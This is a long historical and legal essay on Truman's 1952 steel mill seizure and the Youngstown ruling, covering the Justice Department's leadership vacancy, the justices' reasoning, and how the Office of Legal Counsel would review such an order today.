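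Truman replaced McGrath within hours. At four o'clock that afternoon he told reporters that the attorney general had resigned by telephone, according to the transcript at the Truman Library (1952). When they asked why, he said, "Because he wanted to. The best reason I know." Truman had first spoken to the replacement, James McGranery, less than an hour and a half earlier. McGranery was a federal trial judge in Philadelphia and had once held a senior post in the Justice Department. Few people took the word "resigned" literally, and a historian's account at the History News Network says that Truman fired McGrath.

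Later in the same news conference, a reporter asked Truman about his plans for steel, and he said he had no comment. The union gave its strike notice the next day.

### Seven weeks with an acting attorney general

Philip Perlman ran the Justice Department as acting attorney general while the post was vacant. According to the notes at the front of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports Volume 343* (1952), McGrath's service ended at the close of business on April 7. The formal vacancy therefore began on the day of the seizure, although McGrath can hardly have had much influence after April 3.

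| Date in 1952 | Justice Department | Steel dispute |
|---|---|---|
| April 1 | McGrath still in office | Kayle's memo to Stowe, by his own account |
| April 3 | McGrath fires Morris; Truman removes McGrath and names McGranery | Truman declines to discuss his plans |
| April 4 | Truman formally nominates McGranery | The union calls its strike |
| April 7 | McGrath's service ends | Last full day before the seizure |
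| April 8 | Vacancy begins | Truman signs the order |
| April 24–25 | Perlman acting | Baldridge argues before Judge Pine |
| May 12 | Perlman acting | Perlman begins his Supreme Court argument |
| May 20 | The Senate confirms McGranery | The justices have already voted |
| May 27 | McGranery takes office | Six days before the ruling |

McGranery's confirmation took more than six weeks. Critics brought up his role in a wartime case about government documents, in which the FBI arrested six people and two were fined. Senator Joseph McCarthy promised to have "a great deal to say" about the nomination, according to *The Charlotte News*. Truman complained on May 22 that the Senate should have confirmed McGranery at once, "without all the 'hooey'", according to the Truman Library (1952) transcript.

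McGranery could not easily have helped in the meantime. Truman had told reporters that McGranery would probably stay away from Washington until he had finished his work as a judge and the Senate had confirmed him. If he had advised on the steel case while still a judge, he would also have faced much the same objection as Chief Justice Vinson.

Perlman therefore had two jobs. He had to supervise the department's divisions, including Holmes Baldridge's, while preparing for the Supreme Court as solicitor general. He also inherited the corruption inquiry, because Truman said Morris's files would stay with the attorney general "no matter what happens". From late April, he also had to approve the legality of any wage increase for the steelworkers.

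When the same man does both jobs, the department also loses a check. A solicitor general can warn an attorney general that a policy he has approved will be hard to defend before the Supreme Court. Perlman held both jobs, so there was no separate solicitor general to warn him. But that check is limited, because a solicitor general also works for the president. Nothing suggests that Perlman had doubts about the seizure that he was too busy to raise.

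### Who checked the order?

The Budget Bureau normally reviewed a draft executive order before the attorney general checked its form and legality. The Executive Adjudications Division usually did the legal check. It was the forerunner of today's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which gives the executive branch its authoritative legal opinions. The division also had unstable leadership. The Justice Department's *Supplemental Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel in Volume 1* lists three heads in 1951 alone. Joseph Duggan's term ended in 1952 and Ellis Lyons then took over, but the list gives no months, so either man could have been in charge in April.

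It is unclear which of them, if either, read the steel order, or how long he had it. The order mentions the strike called for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, so nobody could have finished the text before the union gave notice on Friday, April 4. Truman signed it on the night of Tuesday, April 8. Any review of the final version therefore took four days at most, including a weekend, and may have taken only a few hours. Any approval by the department came either before Tuesday, under an attorney general whom Truman had already dismissed, or on Tuesday, the first day of the vacancy.

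John Steelman's bargaining probably made the rush worse. In *Harold L. Enarson Oral History Interview* (Geselbracht, Sowell and colleagues, 1997), Enarson, who worked for Steelman, recalled him as a born optimist who always wanted a little more time to settle a dispute. Enarson recognized that a president who means to seize an industry has to start before the talks have failed. He remembered detailed Pentagon briefings on the need for steel but did not mention any legal review by the Justice Department. His omission is weak evidence that none took place, since he said he knew of the decision only in general terms and was speaking 44 years later.

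There is a small sign that nobody reviewed the order's wording closely. The order cited the laws of the United States as well as the Constitution, but the next day Baldridge told Judge Holtzoff that the seizure rested on inherent power. The phrase about laws was standard in executive orders and may have been included out of habit. But a careful reviewer would have asked which laws it meant, because the companies were sure to point to the ones Truman had chosen not to use.

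By Tuesday evening a reviewer could also have done little, because objecting then would have meant asking Truman to let the strike begin.

### Who approved Baldridge's argument?

Baldridge's appearance before Judge Pine is the best evidence that the department lacked direction. He argued that the courts could not restrain the president, and Marcus (2003), in *Will Youngstown Survive?*, quotes him as extending the same immunity to Sawyer, as the president's "alter ego". Pine asked what would happen if the president told Sawyer to jail Baldridge at once and execute him the next day. Baldridge had no answer, and the judge had to remind him of the Fifth Amendment. Truman repudiated the argument as soon as he heard of it.

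The White House almost certainly had not approved Baldridge's argument. It is harder to say whether Perlman had. Some of the argument was plainly prepared, since Baldridge presented it as "our position" near the start. The first half, that courts could not enjoin a president, had some support because the Supreme Court had refused to do so in *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867). Baldridge went beyond that ruling when he claimed the same protection for a cabinet secretary.

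The government copied its written brief from the Montgomery Ward case rather than improvising it, and Westwood thought this was its real mistake. The old brief relied on the president's powers in a declared war, but the Korean War was undeclared. The companies' lawyers guessed that the department would reuse the old brief, so they wrote their own to answer it before they saw the government's.

Perlman had two weeks between the seizure and the hearing to read the brief. He probably approved it, or at least let it through, because an acting attorney general would hardly leave such a case entirely to a division head. He was busy, and may well have been reassured that the brief followed one the department had used before. But Baldridge went beyond the brief under questioning, and probably nobody had settled with him beforehand how far he could go. A short rehearsal would have raised the obvious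 question of whether there was anything a president could not do.

Baldridge also had a safer argument, that the companies had not shown irreparable harm, and Truman's staff had hoped to win on it. Black recorded that the government did make this argument to Pine. Kayle complained that Baldridge had instead emphasized inherent power, first in the brief and then in court.

In Kayle's version, Baldridge provoked Judge Pine. But Westwood remembered that Pine showed early in the hearing that he meant to decide the constitutional question, and that his mind seemed largely made up before Baldridge stood up. Baldridge tried hard to steer him away from the question and failed. Westwood is the better witness here, since he gained nothing by excusing Baldridge. Baldridge's answers gave the newspapers a scandal, but they probably did not cause Pine to reach the constitutional question.

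The White House staff had at least some communication with Baldridge. The Truman Library lists an undated memo addressed to him in David Stowe's White House files. It may have been sent before the hearing, when the staff could still tell him what they wanted argued, or afterward, possibly in reaction to what he had said.

The department did not shun Baldridge afterward. Perlman took over the oral argument in the Court of Appeals and then in the Supreme Court, but as solicitor general he would have argued a case this important in the Supreme Court anyway. The list of lawyers in the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v Sawyer* puts Baldridge's name directly after Perlman's on the government's brief. This would be a little surprising if Perlman thought Baldridge had defied his instructions.

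### Would a confirmed attorney general have said no?

The argument that the vacancy weakened the legal advice depends on timing. Truman had only an acting attorney general when he made his final decision, between the strike notice on April 4 and the evening of April 8. A confirmed attorney general sits in the cabinet and can tell the president directly that he is about to break the law. An acting one has less authority to do that, especially just after the president has dismissed his boss.

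No formal Justice Department opinion on the steel seizure is known from 1952. A confirmed attorney general might have written one, as Francis Biddle did for Franklin Roosevelt on Montgomery Ward in 1944, and writing it would have forced someone to explain how the president's power fitted with the Taft-Hartley Act. But the vacancy is a poor explanation for the lack of an opinion, because McGrath had two weeks between the wage board's report and his dismissal to write one, and the dispute had been before Truman since December.

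McGrath was also unlikely to have stopped Truman. He had been Truman's campaign chairman in 1948, as *The Charlotte News* recalled, and by the spring of 1952 he was weakened by scandal and fighting to keep his job. Five months earlier, Truman had fired McGrath's own assistant without consulting him. McGranery, the other realistic alternative to an acting attorney general, had just accepted the post from Truman and also seems unlikely to have refused to approve the order.

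The earlier record supports the same conclusion. Tom Clark's claim of inherent power was three years old when Truman dismissed McGrath on April 3. Kayle's warning and most of the staff's work on the alternatives also came before then. Truman's view of the presidency was older still, as Hechler argued, and Enarson attributed the seizure to Truman's deepest convictions about his role as commander in chief.

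Kayle's essay suggests that the dismissal did not weaken the legal advice. He was defending the White House staff and was willing to criticize the Justice Department, so the lack of an attorney general would have been a convenient excuse for bad advice. But he mentioned that an acting attorney general was running the department only in a list of things that had turned the public against the administration. He did not say that the vacancy had affected what anyone told Truman.

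There is perhaps a one in ten chance that a confirmed attorney general would have talked Truman out of the seizure. There is a better chance, though still below 50%, that one would have persuaded him to rely on a narrower legal claim or to ask Congress for authority at the same time.

### The damage to the lawsuit

The vacancy could have done more harm after April 8, when the government had to make several quick decisions in court. Three of them turned out badly, and Perlman was involved in at least two.

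On April 30 the government announced that it would ask the Supreme Court to take the case without waiting for the Court of Appeals to decide its appeal. Westwood, who expected the Court of Appeals to reverse Pine, thought in hindsight that this might have been the government's great mistake. A full-time attorney general could have advised against it, but might well have lost the argument because the decision came from the highest level of the government.

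The next day the judges of the Court of Appeals pressed Perlman about wages. He agreed that the government would not change working conditions before it filed its petition with the Supreme Court. The promise covered barely more than a night, but Westwood saw that it weakened the government's position. If Sawyer could keep wages unchanged until the case reached the justices, it was hard to explain why he could not do so until they ruled. Two days later the Supreme Court ordered him to keep wages unchanged until its ruling.

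The companies also filed their petition first, at 9 a.m. on May 2, which amazed the government's lawyers, who arrived later with theirs. Since both sides had petitioned, the Court's rules gave the companies the opening argument. Perlman asked Vinson to make an exception, but Vinson refused. This was a minor setback, and a department with a confirmed attorney general could have suffered it too.

The pace alone, rather than one overworked man, might explain any weakness in the legal advice. Westwood described those three days as sleepless for the lawyers, and the companies' lawyers worked just as fast. The vacancy probably mattered most in the two weeks before Pine's hearing, when there was time to work out a more moderate position but nobody did.

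The White House stated such a position on May 22, when Truman's press secretary, Joseph Short, had to clarify the president's remark that nobody could take the power of seizure away. Short explained that Truman meant the Supreme Court might properly find that conditions in 1952 had not justified using the inherent power, but that such a ruling would leave the power itself intact. Short thus conceded that judges could decide whether the emergency was serious enough, which Baldridge had denied.

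The argument might still have lost, because it raised the question of why Truman had not used the Taft-Hartley Act. But Baldridge could have used it to answer Pine's question about the execution. The White House stated this position in only a few sentences after a bad news conference. That was six days after the justices had voted, and McGranery was still waiting to take his oath.

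## Why did the Supreme Court not defer as Truman expected?

The Supreme Court deferred to Truman's judgment that a steel strike would be a national emergency, which no justice disputed. But six of the nine justices ruled against him, holding that the choice of how to meet such an emergency belonged to Congress. Most of the six added that Congress had refused in 1947 to let a president meet it by seizing plants.

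Robert Jackson is the clearest example of a justice who was willing to defer to Truman on the emergency but still voted against the seizure. He told the other justices on May 16 that if the president declared an emergency, he would accept the president's judgment, according to conference notes quoted at the law clerks' reunion that Hileman and colleagues transcribed. William Rehnquist, one of his clerks that year, remembered him returning from the conference and saying, "Well, boys, the President got licked." Truman's staff had canvassed the Defense Department about the emergency and verified little else, so their advice was strongest on a question that did not decide the case.

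### The forecast and the votes

Franklin Roosevelt or Truman had appointed all nine justices, which was reason enough for a Democratic White House to feel comfortable. No one there is known to have predicted how each justice would vote. The third column of the table lists the reasons the staff could have had for expecting each justice's support. For four of Roosevelt's appointees, the only reason on record is that he appointed them.

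| Justice | Who appointed him | Reason to count on him | Vote on the seizure | Main reason for the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fred Vinson | Truman, 1946 | Close friend who had probably told Truman it would be lawful | For | Truman was carrying out the defense and price laws until Congress could act |
| Sherman Minton | Truman, 1949 | Friend from the Senate | For | Joined Vinson; the troops needed steel |
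| Stanley Reed | Roosevelt, 1938 | Nothing specific | For | Joined Vinson |
| Harold Burton | Truman, 1945 | Friend from the Senate | Against | Congress had set procedures for such strikes and kept the decision to seize for itself |
| Tom Clark | Truman, 1949 | His letter on inherent power as attorney general | Against | A president must follow the procedures Congress provides for a crisis |
| Robert Jackson | Roosevelt, 1941 | His defense of the 1941 aircraft plant seizure | Against | The seizure was inconsistent with laws Congress had passed |
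| Felix Frankfurter | Roosevelt, 1939 | Nothing specific | Against | Congress had deliberately withheld the power in 1947 |
| William Douglas | Roosevelt, 1939 | Nothing specific | Against | Only Congress can pay for property, so only Congress can authorize taking it |
| Hugo Black | Roosevelt, 1937 | Nothing specific | Against | The order made law, which only Congress can do |

Truman's appointees split two to two, and Roosevelt's voted four to one against the seizure. If Burton and Clark had voted with Truman's other two appointees, Vinson and Minton, Reed's vote would have given Truman a five-to-four win.

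The Court may have come closer to ruling for Truman than the vote suggests. Minton thought Clark would have followed Burton, and Charles Hileman, who clerked for Burton, remembered people saying the same. Hileman did not work for Clark, but the claim fits Clark's reported promise to be Vinson's fifth vote.

The Court's clerks found the case hard. Rehnquist recalled that they took a vote at lunch and divided evenly. They voted on their own views, since most of them did not know what their justices would do. Neal Rutledge, who clerked for Black, told the justice he disagreed with him about the case. So the advisers' legal theory was plausible to some people outside the White House.

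### Black and Douglas on making law

Black's short opinion for the Court made no exception for emergencies, so the army's need for steel, however urgent, could not justify the seizure. He pointed out that Truman's order read like a statute, because it gave reasons for a policy, announced the policy, and authorized an official to issue regulations under it. The Constitution lets a president recommend laws and veto them, Black wrote, but Congress makes them "in both good and bad times."

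Douglas reached the same result through the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. A president cannot raise money, so Douglas argued that only Congress, which could pay for a seizure, could authorize one or make it lawful afterward. He cited *Pewee*, the 1951 coal case, to show that even a temporary seizure is a taking. The government's lawyers had cited the same case as a sign that such seizures were lawful.

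Four justices joined Black's opinion, but three of them also wrote separately on narrower grounds, and Clark did not join it. Marcus adds these four to the three dissenters and counts seven justices who could imagine a president using inherent power on some occasion. Her count is a little generous, because Frankfurter declined to say what a president could do if Congress had passed no laws on the subject. Truman's advisers were still right to think that most of the Court would accept some emergency power, but they wrongly assumed that it covered this case.

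### Jackson's three categories

Jackson agreed with Black but thought a president's powers were not fixed. They rose and fell, he wrote, depending on what Congress had done. He sorted a president's acts into three categories:

1. Congress has authorized the act, directly or by implication. The president then has all his own power plus all the power Congress can give him, and anyone who challenges him faces a heavy burden.
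2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own authority, but there is "a zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share it. If Congress does nothing, it may in practice invite him to act, and the result will probably depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. The act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", because he has only his own powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject.

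The steel seizure did not fit the first category, because the government admitted that no statute authorized it. Truman's lawyers needed it to fit the second, but Jackson ruled that out because Congress had not left the subject open. One law let the government seize a plant that failed to fill government orders, another let it condemn and pay for property, and the Taft-Hartley Act covered strikes that threatened the general economy. Truman had used none of the three, so Jackson put the seizure in the lowest category.

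Subtracting Congress's powers from the president's left Truman with very little, because Congress plainly has power over labor disputes and the taking of property. A court could uphold Truman only by ruling that Congress could not control the seizure of strikebound industries. Truman could not credibly ask for that ruling, since he had twice told Congress that it could reject what he had done. Vinson praised this promise as proof that Truman claimed no unlimited power, but under Jackson's test it damaged Truman's case by conceding that the subject belonged to Congress.

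James Paul, Vinson's clerk, complained half a century later that Jackson never confronted Vinson's main argument. Vinson had argued that Truman was carrying out a mass of existing laws, since Congress had voted tens of billions of dollars for weapons that could not be made without steel. Jackson did reply, briefly. He wrote that the duty to carry out the laws goes only as far as there is law, and that the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without due process of law. Vinson's argument would let a president seize anything that would help a spending program succeed, without any other statute authorizing it.

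### Was a refusal the same as a ban?

The hardest step in Jackson's reasoning is moving the seizure from the second category to the third. No statute prohibited a president from seizing a steel mill. Congress had only rejected an amendment that would have authorized it, and legislators vote against amendments for many different reasons.

Frankfurter supplied most of the evidence that this refusal should count as a ban. Congress had authorized seizures at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits on the time, the purpose or the circumstances. In 1947 the House voted down a general seizure power by more than three to one. Senator Robert Taft told the Senate that he had considered drafting a bill to seize plants and union funds in a general strike, but did not want such a law enacted until the country faced the emergency. The 80-day injunction would give Congress time to pass one.

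Truman knew that the Taft-Hartley Act would force a president to hand the whole problem to Congress if the injunction failed. He had complained about this when he vetoed the bill, and Frankfurter quoted the veto message in a footnote. Frankfurter also noted that after the Korean War began, Truman asked Congress for other emergency powers and got most of them, but never said he needed seizure power. During the 1950 debate, Senator Irving Ives had assured his colleagues that Congress would take only short recesses during the emergency and could act quickly if a serious strike threatened.

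Vinson had a reasonable answer to the argument that Truman should have used the Taft-Hartley Act. Congress had passed the Defense Production Act three years after Taft-Hartley, and the Wage Stabilization Board handled defense disputes under it. In 1951 the House refused to remove that power from the board. Truman had chosen the board's procedure in December, the companies had not objected, and the union had delayed its strike for 99 days. Even John W. Davis, arguing for the companies, told the justices that a president was not obliged to use the Taft-Hartley Act.

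Burton's short reply to this was the best one. Truman could choose either procedure, but neither ended in seizure. After trying one, he could try the other or go to Congress.

Davis also disputed the claim that the Taft-Hartley Act was too slow. He said that in a longshoremen's strike, the government had appointed a board on one day and had its injunction on the fourth. The process had taken five days in the 1951 copper strike, while Truman had predicted that it would take a week or two for steel.

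### How Clark could believe in the power and still vote no

Clark did not take back anything he had written as attorney general. He wrote that the Constitution gives a president extensive authority in a grave emergency and that he did not care whether people called it "inherent", "implied" or "moral". He also quoted Lincoln's question about whether it was possible to lose the nation and still preserve the Constitution.

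Justice Tom Clark based his vote against Truman on *Little v. Barreme* (1804), a case about a ship called the *Flying Fish*. During the naval conflict with France at the end of the 1790s, Congress let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports. The president's instructions also covered ships coming from French ports, and the navy captured the *Flying Fish* on that basis. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the president might well have had the power to order such captures if Congress had not legislated on the matter. But by specifying which ships the navy could take, Congress had excluded the rest, so the capture was unlawful.

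Clark turned this into a two-part rule. If Congress has laid down procedures for a type of crisis, the president must follow them; if it has not, his power depends on how grave the crisis is. Clark then went through the laws as Jackson had, but paid more attention to the Selective Service Act of 1948, which the government had not tried to use. Older versions had let the government seize a plant whose owner "refused" to supply it. The 1948 version also covered an owner who "fails" to, which could include a company stopped by a strike.

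The advisers could have foreseen that Clark might vote against the seizure. His letter, which Jackson's opinion dates to February 2, 1949, was part of the campaign to repeal the Taft-Hartley Act. A lawyer who reread it in March 1952 should have asked what Clark would think given that the act was still in force.

### Judges who had once been the president's lawyers

Jackson had more to explain than Clark, since the government was relying on his own statement from 1941. He listed facts about that year's seizure of an aircraft plant that were not true of the steel mills. The aircraft company had binding contracts with the government, and its owners all but consented to the takeover. The strike broke the union's own agreement, and Jackson described it as a Communist-led political strike. Pickets were also keeping workers from reaching government machinery in the plant.

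Some of these distinctions are better than others, but Jackson did not rely on them alone. As attorney general he had spoken for a client, and he wrote that even if the 1941 seizure were a precedent, he would not let "earlier partisan advocacy" bind his judgment as a judge.

Jackson's years as attorney general may even have made him harder to persuade, because he knew from experience how such claims of power get written. He opened his opinion by saying that anyone who had advised a president in anxious times would see both the practical advantages of undefined powers and their grave dangers. The staff seems to have assumed that a former attorney general would sympathize with a president in trouble.

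Davis, who was now arguing against Truman, had also changed sides. As solicitor general, he had helped write a brief defending President Taft's withdrawal of public oil land. Vinson quoted that brief at length and praised the caliber of its authors.

### An undeclared war and an angry public

Congress had never declared war in Korea, and Perlman told the Court that he was not relying on the powers that come with a declared war. He argued instead that Truman's decision to send troops gave him the power to keep them supplied. Jackson found this alarming because, he wrote, a president who could send soldiers abroad on his own authority could then use their needs to extend his control over the country at home. He pointed out that even in wartime the Third Amendment lets the army lodge soldiers in private houses only as the law prescribes. If the commander in chief needs a law to use private houses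 for his troops, he would seem to need one to seize the steel industry.

Burton also noted the timing of the peace treaty with Japan, which was awkward for the government. The Senate approved the treaty on March 20, the day the wage board reported, and Truman proclaimed it on April 28, the day before Judge Pine's ruling. The government's lawyers were therefore reusing arguments from World War II, the last declared war, while that war was formally ending.

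The war had also become unpopular. Devins argues in *The steel seizure case* that judges might have avoided the question if it had reached them in late 1950 or early 1951, when Congress and the public supported the war. By 1952 the fighting was deadlocked and Truman's approval was at its lowest.

Truman then made things worse on April 17, when a reporter asked whether he could also seize newspapers and radio stations. He did not rule it out, and replied that a president in that position had to do whatever was best for the country. The *New York Times* accused him of creating government by executive decree, and the *Washington Post* predicted that history would remember the seizure as one of the most high-handed acts of any American president. Hechler later called the outcry "cleverly orchestrated", and Kayle also blamed the industry for organizing it. The companies certainly ran a campaign,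 but Truman's answer would have angered editors without one.

Rehnquist, who was chief justice by the time Ken Gormley interviewed him for *President Truman and the Steel Seizure Case* (Gormley and Rehnquist, 2003), thought public opinion influenced the decision. He blamed the government's early claim that the president had all the authority of George III unless the Constitution took it away. He also remembered that Korea, unlike the Second World War, had asked few sacrifices of people at home, so it did not feel like an emergency.

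Rehnquist was there, but he was 27 at the time and was speaking fifty years later. He also said the government had dropped its extreme argument long before the case reached the Supreme Court, but that overstates the government's retreat. Jackson quoted its Supreme Court brief as saying that the Constitution gives the president "all the executive powers of which the Government is capable."

Public anger probably affected whether the Court decided the constitutional question more than how it decided it. Marshall Small, who clerked for Douglas, suspected that the justices might have avoided the case if the government had not claimed so much power. Once they took it, five of the six in the majority relied at least partly on what Congress had done in 1947, which would have been the same if Truman had been popular. Mikva, however, thought the case would have gone very differently for a president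 with 70 or 80 percent approval. He may be right about one or two justices, and two changed votes would have reversed the outcome.

### What one assurance was worth

If Vinson did tell Truman that he would win, it helps to ask how much a promise from one justice could have been worth. Suppose each of the nine was 60 percent likely to support Truman, and that each decided independently of the others. The chance of a majority is the chance of exactly five votes, plus the chance of exactly six, and so on up to nine:

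25.1% + 25.1% + 16.1% + 6.0% + 1.0% = about 73%

If Vinson's vote were certain, Truman would need four of the other eight, and his chance of winning would rise only to about 83 percent.

The real gain was probably smaller, because Truman already expected Vinson's support. If he thought Vinson 90 percent likely to support him, his chance of winning was about 80 percent before they spoke, and the assurance raised it by only two or three points.

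The assumption of independence is also wrong. Minton told his clerks that he would go along with whatever Vinson decided. If Truman knew that, he could count Vinson's promise as two votes, and the chance of winning rises to about 90 percent.

But a more important connection worked against Truman. All nine justices had to read the same statutes, so a weakness in his case could lose him many votes at once. Suppose there was an even chance that the justices would see the case as mainly about the emergency, and that each would then be 90 percent likely to support him. Otherwise they would see it as mainly about what Congress had decided in 1947, and each would be only 30 percent likely to support him. Each justice, taken alone, is still 60 percent likely to vote for Truman, but his chance of winning is now about 55 percent, and a certain vote from Vinson raises it only to about 60 percent.

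These percentages are invented, and nobody could have measured the real ones, but the last version is the closest to what happened. Vinson could promise his own vote and perhaps Minton's, but he could not promise that the others would care more about the emergency than about the Taft-Hartley Act. To judge that risk, Truman needed someone to read him the 1947 debates on the Act.

### Kayle's defense of the advisers

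Kayle thought historians had been unfair to Truman's advisers. He argued that they wanted to stop the strike, make the companies bargain, and settle before any court ruled on the constitutional question, rather than win a great constitutional case. In his view, the plan nearly worked and failed only because the Supreme Court acted too hastily.

The best evidence for this comes from the White House talks of May 3, which Feller called the first real negotiations in the whole dispute. A settlement seemed close until the Supreme Court barred any change in pay. The union had foreseen this danger and, though it had stayed out of the lawsuit until then, Feller had hurriedly written a brief asking the Court not to freeze wages while it considered the case. He believed to the end of his life that the Court had created a constitutional landmark unnecessarily by freezing them.

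At least one company also understood that a settlement might be worth more than a victory in court. Howard Holtzman, a lawyer for the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, told Feller that it had not sued because its managers had imagined telling their board that they had won the case but the men were on strike.

The deal may not have been as close as Feller remembered. He knew about the talks only from Goldberg. The companies had been holding out for a price increase, and Feller did not mention any new offer on prices that day. Bargaining failed when it resumed after the ruling, and the strike went on for more than seven weeks, until the government gave way on prices. Without the wage freeze, there would perhaps have been an even chance of a settlement that weekend.

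Mikva remembered hearing that the two sides were close to a settlement again just before the decision. He and his fellow clerk knew that Truman was going to lose, and they debated whether to call Goldberg and tell him to settle quickly. They wisely decided against it. The report that the two sides were close was courthouse gossip, though, and Feller, who was working for the union, said the talks had stopped once wages were frozen.

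Kayle's defense also leaves out the administration's delay. From April 9, when Judge Holtzoff turned the companies down, until Judge Pine ruled on April 29, no court blocked a wage increase. According to Davis, Sawyer announced three or four times that he meant to change wages, but he never did. A threat loses force when nobody carries it out for three weeks, though a raise would also have strengthened the companies' case for an injunction.

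Frankfurter wanted to avoid constitutional questions more than any other justice in the majority, so he was the sort of judge the staff was hoping for, but he wrote that he could find no way around this one. The union's own brief had shown that a seizure has consequences nobody can measure in money, and he thought the same was true for the companies. He also rejected the argument that the danger to the public was reason enough to refuse an injunction. Presidents claim emergency powers only when the public interest is at stake, so if courts accepted that argument, they could never examine such a claim.

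Kayle was right that the advisers had a sensible goal and that most lawyers in early April expected the courts to move more slowly. But even with a plan to settle before the courts ruled, the staff still had to work out what would happen if the courts ruled first, and they told Truman he would probably win.

### Truman's reaction

Truman was furious, above all with Clark, and Hechler told Gormley that blue smoke was coming out of the White House.

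Truman obeyed the ruling and gave the mills back. He then asked Congress for the power to seize them, which Frankfurter and Burton thought he should have done in the first place. Small recalled that Congress told Truman to use the Taft-Hartley Act and that he still refused.

Truman's refusal to use the Taft-Hartley Act in June is hard to reconcile with what he told Congress in April, that a shutdown was "unthinkable" because of the danger to the armed forces. The Act gave him a lawful way to seek 80 days of steel production, but he let the strike run until late July. Perhaps he thought an injunction would be unfair to workers who had already waited for months. But anyone who had doubted the emergency could now say that Truman preferred a long strike to using a law he disliked.

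Truman never accepted that the justices were right. In a passage Marcus quotes, Truman wrote that it was "not really realistic" to allow a president broad powers only after a declaration of war or an invasion. He argued that modern war had erased the line between military targets and civilian life, and that nobody could separate the economy from defense. This is a serious argument against treating Korea as something less than a war, but it does not answer the other objection, which Clark had put to him most plainly, that Congress had foreseen a strike like this one and told the president what to do about it.

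## Who would advise a president on such a seizure today?

A president who wanted to seize a company today would get most of his legal advice from the White House counsel and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). In early December 2026 the head of OLC is T. Elliot Gaiser, and the attorney general above him is Todd Blanche, President Donald Trump's former defense lawyer. The written procedure gives several lawyers a chance to object, but none of them can stop a president who has decided to act, and he can skip most of the steps.

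### From the idea to the signature

The White House counsel, who holds Charles Murphy's old post, would normally hear of the plan first. In August 2026 Trump announced that his staff secretary, Will Scharf, would soon replace David Warrington as counsel, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo gives Trump playbook to shield outside advisers*.

The White House counsel would ask lawyers at the agencies carrying out the seizure, probably the Commerce or Defense Department, which statutes might cover it and what facts they could prove. The hardest questions would then go to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). The department's *Office of Legal Counsel* page lists the White House counsel among those who may request a written opinion, usually on a question that is complex and important or that divides the agencies. OLC may not advise private persons, so the company facing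 seizure could not ask for its view.

In the Justice Department's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), David Barron, then acting head of OLC, told its lawyers to give candid and independent advice even if it conflicted with what policymakers wanted. They normally hear from the interested agencies before they write an opinion. They can also give advice orally, and in an emergency they may only have time to do that.

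Meanwhile, the draft order would go through the procedure that President John F. Kennedy set in *Executive Order 11030* (1962). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which succeeded the Budget Bureau, first sends the draft to agencies for comment. Many orders go through at least three drafts at this stage, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. OLC then reviews the text for form and legality on the attorney general's behalf, the Office of the Federal Register checks it, and the president signs it.

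If the budget director or the attorney general disapproves, the draft can still go to the president, but only with a statement of the reasons. This rule is useful because the president should at least see a formal objection, but it doesn't cover informal ones. A staff lawyer's doubts, like those Kayle said he put in writing, could still reach a colleague and go no further.

The review for form and legality is also narrower than its name suggests. On January 27, 2017, OLC approved Trump's order barring travelers from seven mostly Muslim countries, and he signed it the same day. Three days later, Sally Yates, the acting attorney general, told the department's lawyers not to defend the order, explaining that OLC had considered only whether it was lawful on its face. Trump fired her that night. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the order four days later.

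The Intercept (2017) found no sign that the travel order had gone through OMB first, as Kennedy's rules require. Nobody enforces those rules against a president. In *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, Richards notes that some orders do not follow the usual process, and WGBH (2017) reported that earlier administrations had also departed from it. During Trump's first week in office in 2017, OLC would not say whether it had approved his orders.

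### What an OLC opinion can and cannot do

Attorneys general have delegated to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) much of the advisory work that the Judiciary Act of 1789 gave them. No statute makes the office's opinions binding, but agencies treat them as binding by custom, and only the attorney general or the president can overrule them. Presidents have let OLC interpret the law for them, but the president's own interpretation is what binds the executive branch, as Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard professor who led the office under George W. Bush, explains in Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*.

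A Justice Department legal opinion also protects the officials who carry out an order, because the department would find it very awkward to prosecute them for doing what its own lawyers had called lawful. An official told to take over a company's offices would therefore want an opinion before acting.

OLC opinions do not bind judges, as a dispute over White House records showed in the spring of 2026. In an opinion dated April 1, OLC concluded that the Presidential Records Act, which makes a president's official records public property, was unconstitutional and that Trump need not comply with it. On May 20 Judge John Bates found the act likely constitutional and ordered most White House staff to follow it from May 26, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026). OLC's view had prevailed inside the government for about eight weeks. The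 owners of a seized company would go to court much sooner, probably the same night.

### Why the office tends to say yes

OLC's lawyers have one client, the executive branch. The president appoints the head of the office with the Senate's consent, can dismiss him at will, and may be able to give him a better job. William Rehnquist, who clerked for Jackson in 1952, ran OLC before President Richard Nixon put him on the Supreme Court.

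Gaiser has also been nominated for a judgeship. McNeil (2026) reported in *Trump seeks to install Elliot Gaiser into a lifetime judgeship in Texas* that Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted him the day after the November 2026 midterms about a vacancy on a federal trial court in Texas. Ludwig (2026) reported in *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama* that the state's other senator, John Cornyn, blocked the committee vote on November 18, and that Gaiser was still running OLC a week later. Nothing suggests that the nomination changed any opinion, but a lawyer hoping for a lifetime appointment has a reason not to refuse the president who can nominate him.

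Secrecy makes it easier to approve a weak argument. The Office of Legal Counsel decides which of its opinions to publish and when. It released one on the debt limit in April 2024, nearly three years after writing it. Its volume for 2020 contains five previously unpublished opinions, including one on the use of emails hacked by a foreign adversary. Officials might stop asking hard questions if the answers always became public, which is a decent reason for keeping some opinions secret. But if the office kept an opinion on a seizure secret, the company's lawyers could not point out its mistakes before the president acted.

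OLC also gives great weight to its own earlier opinions. Unlike a court's precedents, which come from cases in which both sides argued, these opinions mostly come from requests by officials who wanted to do something. Truman's lawyers relied on Jackson's 1941 statement in much the same way. OLC relies on opinions written under presidents of either party. In 2018 it defended Trump's airstrikes on Syria partly with an opinion it had written for President Barack Obama on Libya.

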